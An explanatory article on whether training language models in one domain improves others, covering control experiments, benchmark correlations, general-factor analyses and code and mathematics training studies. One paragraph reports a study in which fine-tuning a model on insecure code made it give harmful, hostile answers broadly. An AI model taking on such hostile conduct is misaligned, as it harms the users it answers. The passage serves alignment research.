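# Spillover of AI capability gains across domains

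## What is a capability spillover?

A capability spillover is an improvement in one kind of task that comes from training an AI system on another kind. Suppose a developer trains a language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on many mathematics problems to make it better at mathematics. If the training also improves the model's arguments in philosophy, which the developer was not trying to improve, that second gain is a spillover.

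The gain may have come from the mathematics training, or it may have happened whatever the developer had trained the model on. The difference matters for forecasting AI. If training in a few fields improves performance in nearly all the others, a broadly competent system needs training in only those few; otherwise, someone has to build training material for each field.

### The stages of training

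Developers build a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large and varied collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but is poor at answering questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a user starts a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, a gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday.

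Post-training is all the training that happens after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call training "on-policy" when the model learns from answers it has just generated.

For questions without a reference answer, the score usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between competing answers to predict which answers they prefer. For arithmetic or code, a program can check the result, and the method is then called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models, introduced the name. Developers track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule, and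 almost every claim about spillover is ultimately a claim about benchmark scores.

### Why a second skill may rise

The most ordinary explanation for a better philosophy score is direct training, where developers include philosophy questions in the training data or run a separate round of training on them.

A capability spillover occurs when training in one domain improves a model's performance in another. For example, working through mathematical proofs might make a model more likely to check each step of an argument or look for a counterexample, and both habits are useful in philosophy. The technical term *transfer* is broader and covers cases where training in one domain helps, harms or has no effect on performance in another.

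Common causes, such as a larger model or more varied pretraining text, raise many abilities at once without any one ability helping another. A new commercial model often differs from its predecessor in its base model, data and post-training, so comparing the two versions cannot isolate spillover.

A correlation between two abilities doesn't show that training one improves the other. In psychology, *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) notes that chess masters and expert musicians seem on average more intelligent than the general population, and that some researchers went on to claim that chess and music lessons improve children's minds. But more intelligent children may be more likely to stick with chess. Language models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, and this correlation can be misread in the same way.

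### Measuring spillover

The way out is a comparison with a model that missed the mathematics and had everything else. Take two copies of the same model. Train one on domain A. Train the other, the control, with the same amount of computation on neutral material, meaning material with no special bearing on A or on B. Then:

spillover from A to B = (B score of the copy that trained on A) − (B score of the control)

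Here is an invented example, with scores out of 100.

| | Before | After mathematics training | Control model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40 | 60 | 41 |
| Philosophy | 50 | 54 | 52 |

Compared with the control, the mathematics training added 60 − 41 = 19 points in mathematics and 54 − 52 = 2 points in philosophy. The spillover is 2 points, or about a tenth of a point for each point gained in mathematics. Someone without a control model would subtract the starting scores instead, find gains of 20 and 4, and report twice the true spillover. They could even mistake a negative spillover for a positive one. If the control had scored 55 in philosophy, the trained model's score would still have risen from 50 to 54, but the mathematics training would have lowered it by a point.

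A two-point difference is also hard to detect. On a test of 200 questions, a score near 50 has a standard error of about 3.5 points from the choice of questions alone. It takes about 5,000 questions to tell 54 from 52 with any confidence, if the two models' errors are independent.

*When Domains Interact* (2026) illustrates the need for a control. The study used RL to train separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on data from four domains, then tested each copy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Every copy gained about 20 points, with mathematics data producing the best final score and puzzle data the smallest gain. A team that had run only the puzzle experiment could have reported a large spillover from puzzles to mathematics. That may be the right interpretation, and the paper itself treats mathematics as a skill that training in other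 domains readily improves. But since all four datasets had nearly the same effect, part of the gain may come from something they share, such as practice in setting out an answer in the expected form. A fifth copy, given neutral training, would help separate these explanations.

Published measures of spillover often lack a control. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a Transferability Index, which divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics. Both gains are measured against the base model, so the index includes changes that any training would have produced. The paper's comparison between training methods is better controlled, since both methods start from the same base model and use the same mathematics questions.

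Neutral material is hard to choose. Text about gardening may teach a model something about careful explanation, or it may erode skills the model had. Either effect shifts the baseline, so a careful experimenter would try more than one control.

### Near, far and negative transfer

Gobet and Sala's *Cognitive training* defines near transfer as the transfer of a skill between closely related domains, as when someone studies algebra and gets better at geometry. Far transfer occurs between loosely related domains, as when someone studies algebra and gets better at Chinese. For a language model, transfer from mathematics to physics would be near, and transfer from mathematics to moral philosophy would be far. Formal logic is closer to mathematics than the label "philosophy" suggests, which is a reason to check what a philosophy benchmark contains.

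Distance also has more than one dimension. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) lists nine along which transfer in people can vary, and rejects the idea of a single effect size for far transfer. That seems right for models too. We can't say whether mathematics transfers without specifying what it should transfer to and which training method is used.

In people, near transfer is uncontested, but apparent far transfer largely disappears when researchers tighten the controls. Gobet and Sala pooled studies of working-memory exercises, video games, music lessons, chess and similar programmes. With all control groups included, the average far-transfer effects were small, between 0.04 and 0.19 standard deviations. They then kept only studies with active controls, where the comparison group also does some engaging activity, and corrected for journals' preference for positive results.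 The effects fell to between −0.03 and 0.02. The active control group serves the same purpose as the control model above. Gobet and Sala conclude that far transfer from such training does not exist, but *Toward a Science of Effective Cognitive Training* describes the matter as still hotly debated. The human result does not predict what a language model will do, since a few weeks of brain games have little in common with a large RL run, but weak controls and selective publication could also make spillover in models look larger than it is.

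Transfer can also be negative. When Huan and colleagues used SFT to train a base model on a larger model's mathematics solutions, its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell from 69.2 to 42.3. Severe losses of this kind are usually called catastrophic forgetting. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports this asymmetry between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended tasks.

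### Acquiring a skill and drawing one out

A model's score can rise because it has learned something new, or because it now does reliably what it could already do occasionally. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) calls the first capability creation and the second capability elicitation. The paper distinguishes them using accessible support, the set of behaviours a model can in practice produce within a limited number of attempts. The limit matters because a language model gives almost any string of words some tiny probability, and so could in principle produce almost anything.

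One of their formulas shows how far drawing out can go. A common form of RL rewards good answers and penalises the model for drifting from its starting point; β is the strength of the penalty. For two possible answers a and b, with starting probabilities p, final probabilities q and rewards R, the best trade-off satisfies

log(q_a / q_b) = log(p_a / p_b) + (R_a − R_b) / β

Suppose a model answers a philosophical question with a sound argument once in 100 attempts and a sloppy one otherwise. The sound argument earns a reward of 1 and the sloppy one earns 0. With β at 1, training raises the sound argument's share to about 3 in 100. With β at 0.1, the share passes 99 in 100. A benchmark that allows one attempt per question would then show a very large gain, even though the model could already produce the sound argument before training.

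*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) lays out evidence on both sides of the question of whether RL mostly draws out abilities a model already has or teaches it new ones. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models after RL far outscore their base models when each gets a single attempt, but that the base models often catch up when both get many, which looks like drawing out existing abilities. Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught models two operations, f and g, separately, and withheld the combination f(g(x)). The models then learned the combination through RL, and what they had learned carried over to new settings, which is hard to explain as drawing out alone.

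Qu answers that it depends on the base model. In tests on three small models, RL could fail completely if the model never found a full solution during training, even when it had mastered every component. After a modest amount of supervised practice at combining the components, the models could find full solutions, and RL then produced large gains.

Lambert compares the base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car, which a team keeps all season while it makes the car faster by improving everything around it. The Allen Institute for AI raised a small model's benchmark average from 35 to 48 by changing only its post-training. But Lambert thinks the comparison probably holds only for light post-training and fits the leading models less well, since their developers now use far more computation for reinforcement learning.

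Both processes count as spillover under the counterfactual measure, but they differ in how much further the gains can go. If mathematics training only draws out habits of argument that the model learned in pretraining, it should stop improving philosophy once those habits are reliable. If it builds new ways of reasoning, the gains have no such obvious limit.

### What "without direct training" can mean

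Strictly speaking, almost no large language model improves at philosophy without training on it, because the pretraining text includes philosophy. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes an early public collection that contains 2.38 GiB of papers from PhilPapers, a database of philosophy publications. The papers make up 0.38% of the mix, and each appears twice in one pass through the whole collection. At the average document length, that is about 34,000 papers, more than any philosopher will read. Gao and colleagues included them for their abstract and conceptual discussion. The collection's books and its copy of Wikipedia presumably add more philosophy. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a far larger collection of 24 trillion tokens, has "Philosophy and psychology" as one of the ten top-level classes in its subject scheme.

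Post-training also contributes. The people whose choices train a reward model compare answers to many kinds of questions and often prefer the better argued one, though they also tend to prefer longer answers, which makes the signal noisy. Some of the attention to philosophy is deliberate. The University of Richmond's *Why Are Big AI Labs Hiring So Many Philosophers?* (2026), a summary of an article in The Economist, lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and IBM among the companies that use ideas ranging from Socratic questioning to Kantian ethics to shape how their models reason. *Philosophy Assessment Specialist*, an advert from the recruiter Mercor reposted on the job board aitrainer.work, offers expert philosophers $42.50 a task to write and check multiple-choice philosophy questions for an AI research project. Such questions can be used to test or train a model.

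The phrase is therefore usable only in a weaker sense, meaning that the developer aimed no post-training at the domain. In an experiment with open data, readers can check this by going through the training set. Outsiders mostly can't check it for a commercial model, so a claim that one learned philosophy without targeted post-training deserves some suspicion.

### Abilities and dispositions

Training can also spread changes in a model's inclinations, as distinct from its abilities. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of selected questions, while the original model gave none. A model can become hostile in this way without becoming more capable, so the result is not evidence that abilities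 spread as widely. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for this effect, reports capability separately from misconduct and pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training changes conduct so broadly.

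## Why do scores on unrelated tests rise together?

A language model that ranks high on a mathematics benchmark usually ranks high on coding and reasoning benchmarks too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the same models in the same order and 0 when one order doesn't help predict the other. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73 across 17 benchmarks (the same article elsewhere counts 15).

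Epoch also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between two in different categories. A coding test therefore predicts models' ranking in mathematics almost as well as a second mathematics test does.

Strong spillover would produce this pattern, but so would developers who work on every skill at once.

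### One scale for models and tests

Epoch condenses the scores into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Averaging won't do, because few models have taken the same tests. The index relies instead on item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

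expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score climbs from there. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4. But a model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

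A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for the values that best reproduce the known scores. This is possible because different models have taken some of the same tests. Suppose model X has taken tests 1 and 2, and model Y has taken tests 2 and 3. Their results on test 2 show which model is stronger, and their other results then show how tests 1 and 3 compare in difficulty. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes them by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The index currently covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

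The formula gives each model a single capability number, so the existence of the index is not evidence that models have only one capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They say the one-number assumption is false, but they adopted it for simplicity, to see whether it would still be informative. The evidence is how well the single number reproduces the separate scores. It accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate how well the index works, because the same scores were used to fit it.

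Ho and colleagues also compared capability with the time horizon measured by METR, an evaluation organisation. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Capability predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect), while scores on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, predicted it with an R² of 0.75. So the capability number contains some information that a single good benchmark lacks.

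### Principal component analysis

The ECI assumes a single dimension. Principal component analysis (PCA) instead finds the dimensions that best summarise a table of scores and measures how much of the variation each one accounts for. The example below uses four invented models and two tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Philosophy | Mathematics, standardised | Philosophy, standardised | First component |
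|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | −1.34 | −1.00 | −1.66 |
| B | 40 | 30 | −0.45 | −1.00 | −1.02 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| D | 80 | 70 | 1.34 | 1.00 | 1.66 |

To apply PCA, researchers first standardise each test's scores by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. This keeps a test from counting for more just because its scores are more spread out. Each model then gets one number, a weighted sum of its standardised scores. PCA chooses the weights that spread the models out as far as possible, under the rule that the squares of the weights sum to 1. Without this rule, huge weights could make the spread as large as one liked. For two positively correlated tests, the best weights are always equal, about 0.71 each.

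The numbers in the last column have a variance of 1.89. The two standardised tests have a variance of 1 each, so the first component covers about 95% of the total variation. The second component covers the remaining 5%. It is the contrast between the tests, with weights of 0.71 and −0.71. Model B is better at mathematics than expected from its overall level, and model C is worse. PCA constructs the second component to be uncorrelated with the first.

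For K tests that all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

The first principal component explains 20% of the variance in scores on five unrelated tests, and 76% if every pair of tests correlates at 0.7. A large first component therefore reflects the average correlation between the tests and adds no information about what causes it.

Greg Burnham ran this analysis on the data behind the index in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), keeping benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance. Every weight was positive, and the main ones were fairly close together, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond down to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Researchers call this component a general capability factor. Burnham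 then ran PCA on a same-shaped table of random numbers to see how large a component chance alone could produce. Only one other component was even borderline when compared with the random results.

That component gives positive weights to tests in which a model acts over many steps: The Agent Company, which simulates office work (0.42), two tests of operating a computer (0.37 and 0.35), and a factory-building game (0.33). It gives negative weights to two vision tests (−0.35 and −0.28) and to FrontierMath Tier 4 (−0.26). Burnham couldn't work out what the component represented until a colleague said "it's Claude", which led to the name "Claudiness". The five highest-scoring models on the component were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

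Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Google's Gemini models scored higher. Both analyses use Epoch's collection of scores, so they aren't independent, but the pattern fits what Anthropic is known to have worked on.

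### The deep world and the contingent world

Burnham offers two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at superficially unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each takes separate work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything, so developers work on all the abilities.

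The invented scores above could come from either world. Here are two sets of hidden causes that generate them.

| Model | Deep world: general ability | Contingent world: $ million spent on mathematics | Contingent world: $ million spent on philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 7 |

In the deep world, a model's mathematics score is ten times its ability, and its philosophy score is ten times its ability plus or minus ten points of luck. In the contingent world, each score is ten times the money spent on that subject. Both worlds produce the same scores, so in both the correlation is 0.89 and the first principal component explains 95% of the variance. No statistic computed from the scores can distinguish the two worlds.

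If the developer now trains model B on mathematics until its score rises from 40 to 50, the effect on philosophy depends on the world. In the deep world, the model's general ability must have gone from 4 to 5, so its philosophy score rises from 30 to 40, a spillover of ten points. In the contingent world, the developer has spent another million on mathematics, and philosophy stays at 30, so there is no spillover. To find out which world it is in, a laboratory has to run a controlled experiment that trains a model in one subject and measures the change in another.

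The truth could also lie between Burnham's two worlds. If the scores rise together because of a common cause such as model size, building a bigger model would raise scores on all the tests, as in the deep world, but training the existing model on mathematics would have the effect expected in the contingent world.

Some evidence supports this possibility. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) asked whether the factors that researchers extract from benchmarks are really capabilities. Using results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, Kearns argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size. Kearns then fitted a statistical model in which size affects several capabilities, and those capabilities affect the scores. The dominant factor disappeared. The new model fitted better than ordinary factor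 analysis by measures that penalise complexity, and it predicted benchmarks left out of the fit more accurately than the scaling-law method did.

Model size explains less of the correlation between scores when the models are similar in size and differ mainly in their later training. But the effect of size still shows that a general factor can be real without being evidence of spillover from one subject to another.

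Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent world. If work on agentic coding (writing software over many steps with little supervision) had improved everything equally, Claude models should also have been exceptional at advanced mathematics, and they weren't. He calls this weak evidence. He thinks developers' spending on specialised training data is better evidence, though models might still generalise well from that data. There are past examples of both worlds. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, whereas early language models, trained only to predict text, overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

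Even if scores rise together only because developers train models for many fields at once, broad progress could continue. Developers could keep adding training material for one field after another as long as they had the money, but they would have to pay for the gains in each field separately.

### How much of the factor is an artefact?

Scores on unrelated tests rise together partly because the data include models released years apart, and the newer of two such models is better at almost any task. METR's time horizon data, for example, include both GPT-2 XL from 2019 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025, and nearly every pair of tests would rank those two in the same order. Epoch gives this as a main limitation of its correlations. Rankings can differ more when a benchmark covers only recent models, as Fiction.liveBench does.

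Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove the effect of time. He took 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks and fitted a linear trend of score against release date for each benchmark. Date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores. He then repeated the PCA on how far each model scored above or below the trend for its date. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, with a mean of 0.71. So the passage of time explains only part of the general factor. Among these 19 models, those that scored above the trend in mathematics also tended to score above it in coding.

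The effect of missing scores is harder to assess. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations. The ECI can be calculated despite the gaps, but standard PCA needs a full table, so Burnham filled each gap with a weighted average from the five nearest neighbours in the data. A filled-in score follows the existing pattern and lacks the irregularities of a real one, so filling gaps tends to make the first component look stronger.

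The choice of tests also matters. The ADeLe Team, which promotes a rival method of evaluation, points out that factor analysis detects only abilities that vary between models. If all models of a generation have a skill, or all lack it, the skill can't show up as a factor, however important it is. The team also complains that the benchmarks in Burnham's analysis mostly test reasoning and mathematics. A factor shared by a dozen kinds of reasoning test may not extend to other kinds of test. Developers can also train for well-known benchmarks, which raises several scores together without much change in ability. Epoch AI admits this risk, and tries to limit cherry-picked results by running some tests itself and taking other results from independent leaderboards.

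Epoch treats ECI points as equal intervals, so going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that these intervals are determined by the assumed S-shaped curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other curves could fit the data about as well and give different distances. The essay adds that people design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so a change in the trend could come from the tests as much as from the models.

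This is a serious problem for measuring how fast AI is improving, but it has little effect on the general factor, because rank correlations use only the order of the models. The correlation between models' ECI scores and their rank by ECI is about 0.97, by the essay's estimate.

### One factor, three or eighteen

Earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić (2023) found one. Ilić and Gignac (2024) tested 591 models on 12 benchmarks and again found a dominant factor, which explained about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence because it resembled acquired knowledge more than skill with new problems.

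More recently, in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) also found a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. They then gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people: finding the missing piece in a grid of patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens without reopening the wrong ones, and sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks, which suggests that the factor extends beyond the usual exam questions.

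The image version of the pattern test was an exception, with a correlation of only 0.09. It correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another abstract puzzle test, though on just six models. Correlations from so few models are very uncertain. In a sample of ten, a true correlation of 0.6 could still come out near zero. But there were problems with vision elsewhere in the study too. On the box-searching test, GPT-5 scored 0.63 when it saw the boxes as an image and 0.99 when it also had a text description. Burnham's vision tests stood apart from the agentic ones in the same way. The general factor may mostly reflect ability at work done in text.

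Krakauer thinks the factor is breaking up. On four benchmarks, the first component covered 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. That drop would be consistent with developers having begun to specialise, but the 64% is based on only four models. When Krakauer added models one at a time and kept the old ones in, the share never fell below 90% and ended at 93%. However, this pooled figure includes the spread between old and new models, which can raise the share.

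He also reports that most benchmarks correlate negatively once the general factor is removed, with a mean of −0.24, and interprets this as specialisation that the general factor hides. The negative average is largely a result of arithmetic. When five tests have nearly equal weights, removing their common component leaves each model with scores that sum to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others. This alone produces a mean correlation of about −0.25. The pairs that stay positively correlated are more informative. MATH, a set of competition problems, still correlates with GPQA Diamond (0.59), and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, still correlates with the coding test HumanEval (0.53).

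Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside its general index. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model at 160, but less well elsewhere. Statisticians can go further and estimate several abilities for each model, with each benchmark depending on them in different proportions. But with only a handful of scores per model, quite different sets of abilities can fit the data equally well, so the choice between them depends on the analyst's assumptions.

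The ADeLe Team avoids the choice by defining abilities in advance. It rates how much each question demands of 18 capabilities, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences, and builds a profile of each model from its successes and failures. When the method compared a question the model got right with one it got wrong, both from kinds of task the method hadn't seen, it gave the first a higher probability of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model (guessing would give 50%). But naming 18 capabilities doesn't show that they are independent, since a single cause could still raise most of them together. Models seem to have one strong common dimension with several weaker ones under it, of which vision is the clearest.

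### The general factor in people

Psychologists have debated the cause of the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a general intelligence, *g*, underlies performance on all of them. Few psychologists doubt the pattern itself. In people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in scores, as Krakauer notes in a review of this debate, and separate sets of tests yield *g* factors that correlate above 0.95.

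Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy, and Arthur Jensen later linked it to the speed or efficiency of the brain. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate without any such general ability. If the mind has 100 small independent processes and each test draws on a random 50 of them, two tests will share about 25 processes, and their scores will correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5. Process overlap theory is a related modern account. In another account, mutualism, abilities start out separate and strengthen one another as a child develops.

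These accounts imply different effects of training. If *g* is a single capacity and practice can raise it, practice at one thing should help everywhere. On Thomson's account, the effect depends on which processes improve. Practice that improved a random part of what one test needs would bring about half the benefit to the other test, while practice that improved only processes specific to chess would bring none. Mutualism comes closest to spillover because it holds that growth in one ability causes growth in another.

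As the previous section described, the far-transfer effects that Gobet and Sala pooled from chess, music and memory training fell to about zero under strict controls. Such studies could miss small effects that build up over a whole childhood, so mutualism may still be correct. But in humans, the one population where researchers have tested this for decades, two scores rising together does not imply that training one will raise the other.

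Language models differ from people in ways that can either weaken or strengthen the case for spillover. Krakauer points out that developers build each model to improve on the last, train models on overlapping text and know the benchmarks in advance, all of which can produce correlations without spillover. But training adjusts much of a model's network at once, which may make a gain in one field more likely to reach another.

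### Looking for an unusual test

To learn more without a training experiment, Burnham suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure no model has seen it in training, and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. In a deep world they should, but if developers have raised each score by training for it, scores for a skill nobody trained for should lag behind.

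He sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what was in the models' training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks also tend to attract attention when the best models fail them, so the well-known strange tests may be a biased sample.

Epoch AI has since built something close to what he describes. *Mystery Game Puzzles* tests models on a game whose identity is secret. A program plays random games, stops partway through, and keeps positions that have a single best move. The model receives the position as text and must find the move. Epoch withholds the prompts, example positions and transcripts so that no developer can train on the game. The design follows Epoch's *Chess Puzzles*, which uses 100 new positions but a game that is familiar to language models.

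Epoch now includes the mystery game in the ECI, so using the game as Burnham's test would require comparing its scores with an index that excludes it. A high correlation would count against the strictest version of the contingent world, in which a capability improves only if a developer pays to improve it. It wouldn't prove that mathematics training had helped, because larger models might simply be better at unfamiliar games.

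Epoch AI's other unusual test shows how quickly such evidence can change. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), published in July, models repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game that combines deck-building with turn-by-turn tactics. Their scores stayed roughly flat and well below an expert's. Since the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, however, Epoch AI has seen frontier models score above the median human on average. A believer in the deep world would expect such a gain on a game so different from ordinary benchmarks, but only OpenAI knows how many board games it used in training.

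## Does training in one domain improve performance in another?

Researchers test whether training in one domain improves performance in another by changing what a model trains on and measuring the effect elsewhere, because benchmark correlations can't show this. They often find an improvement, but its size varies widely between pairs of domains, and some training methods make the model worse outside the domain it trained on.

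### From English to Python

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much pretraining on English helps a model predict Python, a programming language. They pretrained models of different sizes on English text, fine-tuned them on Python, and tested how well they predicted Python code they hadn't seen. They also trained models of the same sizes on Python alone, and worked out how much more Python those models would have needed to do equally well. This extra amount is the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python is scarce, it follows

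D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. For transfer from English to Python, the best fit has k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

Take a model with 100 million parameters, fine-tuned on a million characters of Python:

D_T = 19,000 × 1,000,000^0.18 × 100,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 12 × 1,096 ≈ 250 million

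When this model is fine-tuned on one million characters of Python, pretraining on English is worth 250 million characters of Python (D_T), or 250 times the fine-tuning data. With ten million characters of fine-tuning data, D_T rises to 380 million, but that is only 38 times the fine-tuning data. English helps most when there is little Python to train on. It also helps bigger models more: ten times as many parameters multiply D_T by 2.4, about as much as a hundredfold increase in fine-tuning data would.

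The formula is only roughly right for any one model. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the measured curves give a multiplier of about 1,000, while the formula gives about 475.

Some of the benefit may have little to do with English. The comparison models had no pretraining, so D_T includes anything that a model would learn from predicting almost any text. Python files also contain English, in comments and function names. The English collection might also have contained stray Python. For the larger models, the benefit was about what they would have gained if Python had made up 0.3% of the collection, so Hernandez and colleagues deliberately added that much. If stray Python had explained the whole benefit, this should have doubled the effective data. It increased by a factor of 4.5, and they concluded that most of the benefit was real transfer.

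Pretraining on data more similar to Python helped more. When other programming languages made up half of the pretraining data, the fitted values were k = 210,000 and α = 0.096. These give 870 million characters in the example above, 3.5 times the figure for English alone. Hernandez and colleagues still judged training on Python itself to be much better than training on other programming languages.

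Pretraining could also do harm. When small models had plenty of Python to train on, those pretrained on English did worse than those trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times the Python they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, and suggest that the pretrained weights could no longer learn well from new data. They didn't test whether better settings would have fixed the problem, or whether large models have it too.

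The earlier work studied a single target and measured how well models predict text, not how well they solve problems. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) later estimated a "transfer gap" between two kinds of data, which is roughly the most that pretraining on one could contribute to the other if the pretraining data were unlimited. A developer could use such an estimate to judge whether additional general data can substitute for expensive examples of the task itself.

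### Program code in the pretraining mix

The reverse question, whether training on code helps with tasks other than programming, has attracted more attention because many developers came to believe that code teaches models to reason. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) supported this belief, finding that adding code during either pretraining or later fine-tuning improved logical reasoning, usually with little harm to other tasks such as reading comprehension.

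*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) distinguishes two ways to add code to training data. Suppose a developer starts with 100 billion tokens of text. In a competitive design, 20 billion tokens of code replace 20 billion tokens of text. In an additive design, the model trains on all 100 billion tokens of text plus 20 billion tokens of code. A competitive experiment measures whether code is more useful than the text it replaced, so the model trained with code can perform worse even if the code taught it something. In an additive experiment, the model trained with code can perform better just because it trained for longer.

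More recent work has been less favourable to code. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) compared models trained on a full collection of data with models trained on the same number of tokens without any code. The models with code scored 14% lower on mathematics on average, and the losses were greatest on hard problems (47% on OlympiadBench and 72% on Minerva-Math). Because the number of tokens was fixed, the models without code presumably saw more mathematics instead. The experiment is therefore good evidence that code is a poor substitute for mathematics when training tokens are limited, but not that code damages mathematical ability. Removing the mathematics data had little effect on programming, although including it did lower scores on some tests of reasoning about code.

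Training on code also lowered scores on tests of everyday physical knowledge. In the same study, the models trained with code did about 2% worse on PIQA, which asks how to do practical things with objects, and on HellaSwag, which asks what happens next in an ordinary scene. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) found the same pattern when it compared code shares of 25%, 35% and 45%. In models with a billion parameters, scores fell as the share rose on both HellaSwag (correlation −0.94) and PIQA (−0.77), while scores on SIQA, a test of social common sense, went up (0.51). With only three shares to compare, the SIQA result could easily be chance. The declines on HellaSwag and PIQA are more credible because two separate studies found them and because they have an obvious explanation, which is that programs contain few descriptions of physical events.

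### Training on mathematics alone

Post-training experiments more closely resemble what developers do when they train a model for mathematics. Huan and colleagues (latest version at the ICML conference, 2026) tested more than 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, that other teams had already trained to reason. They used 12 benchmarks in three groups.

| Group | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, OlympiadBench |
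| Other reasoning | LiveCodeBench (programming), GPQA Diamond (graduate science), ACPBench (planning), HeadQA (health-care exams) |
| Non-reasoning | CoQA (questions about a passage), IFEval (following instructions), HaluEval (spotting invented facts), MC-TACO (common sense about time) |

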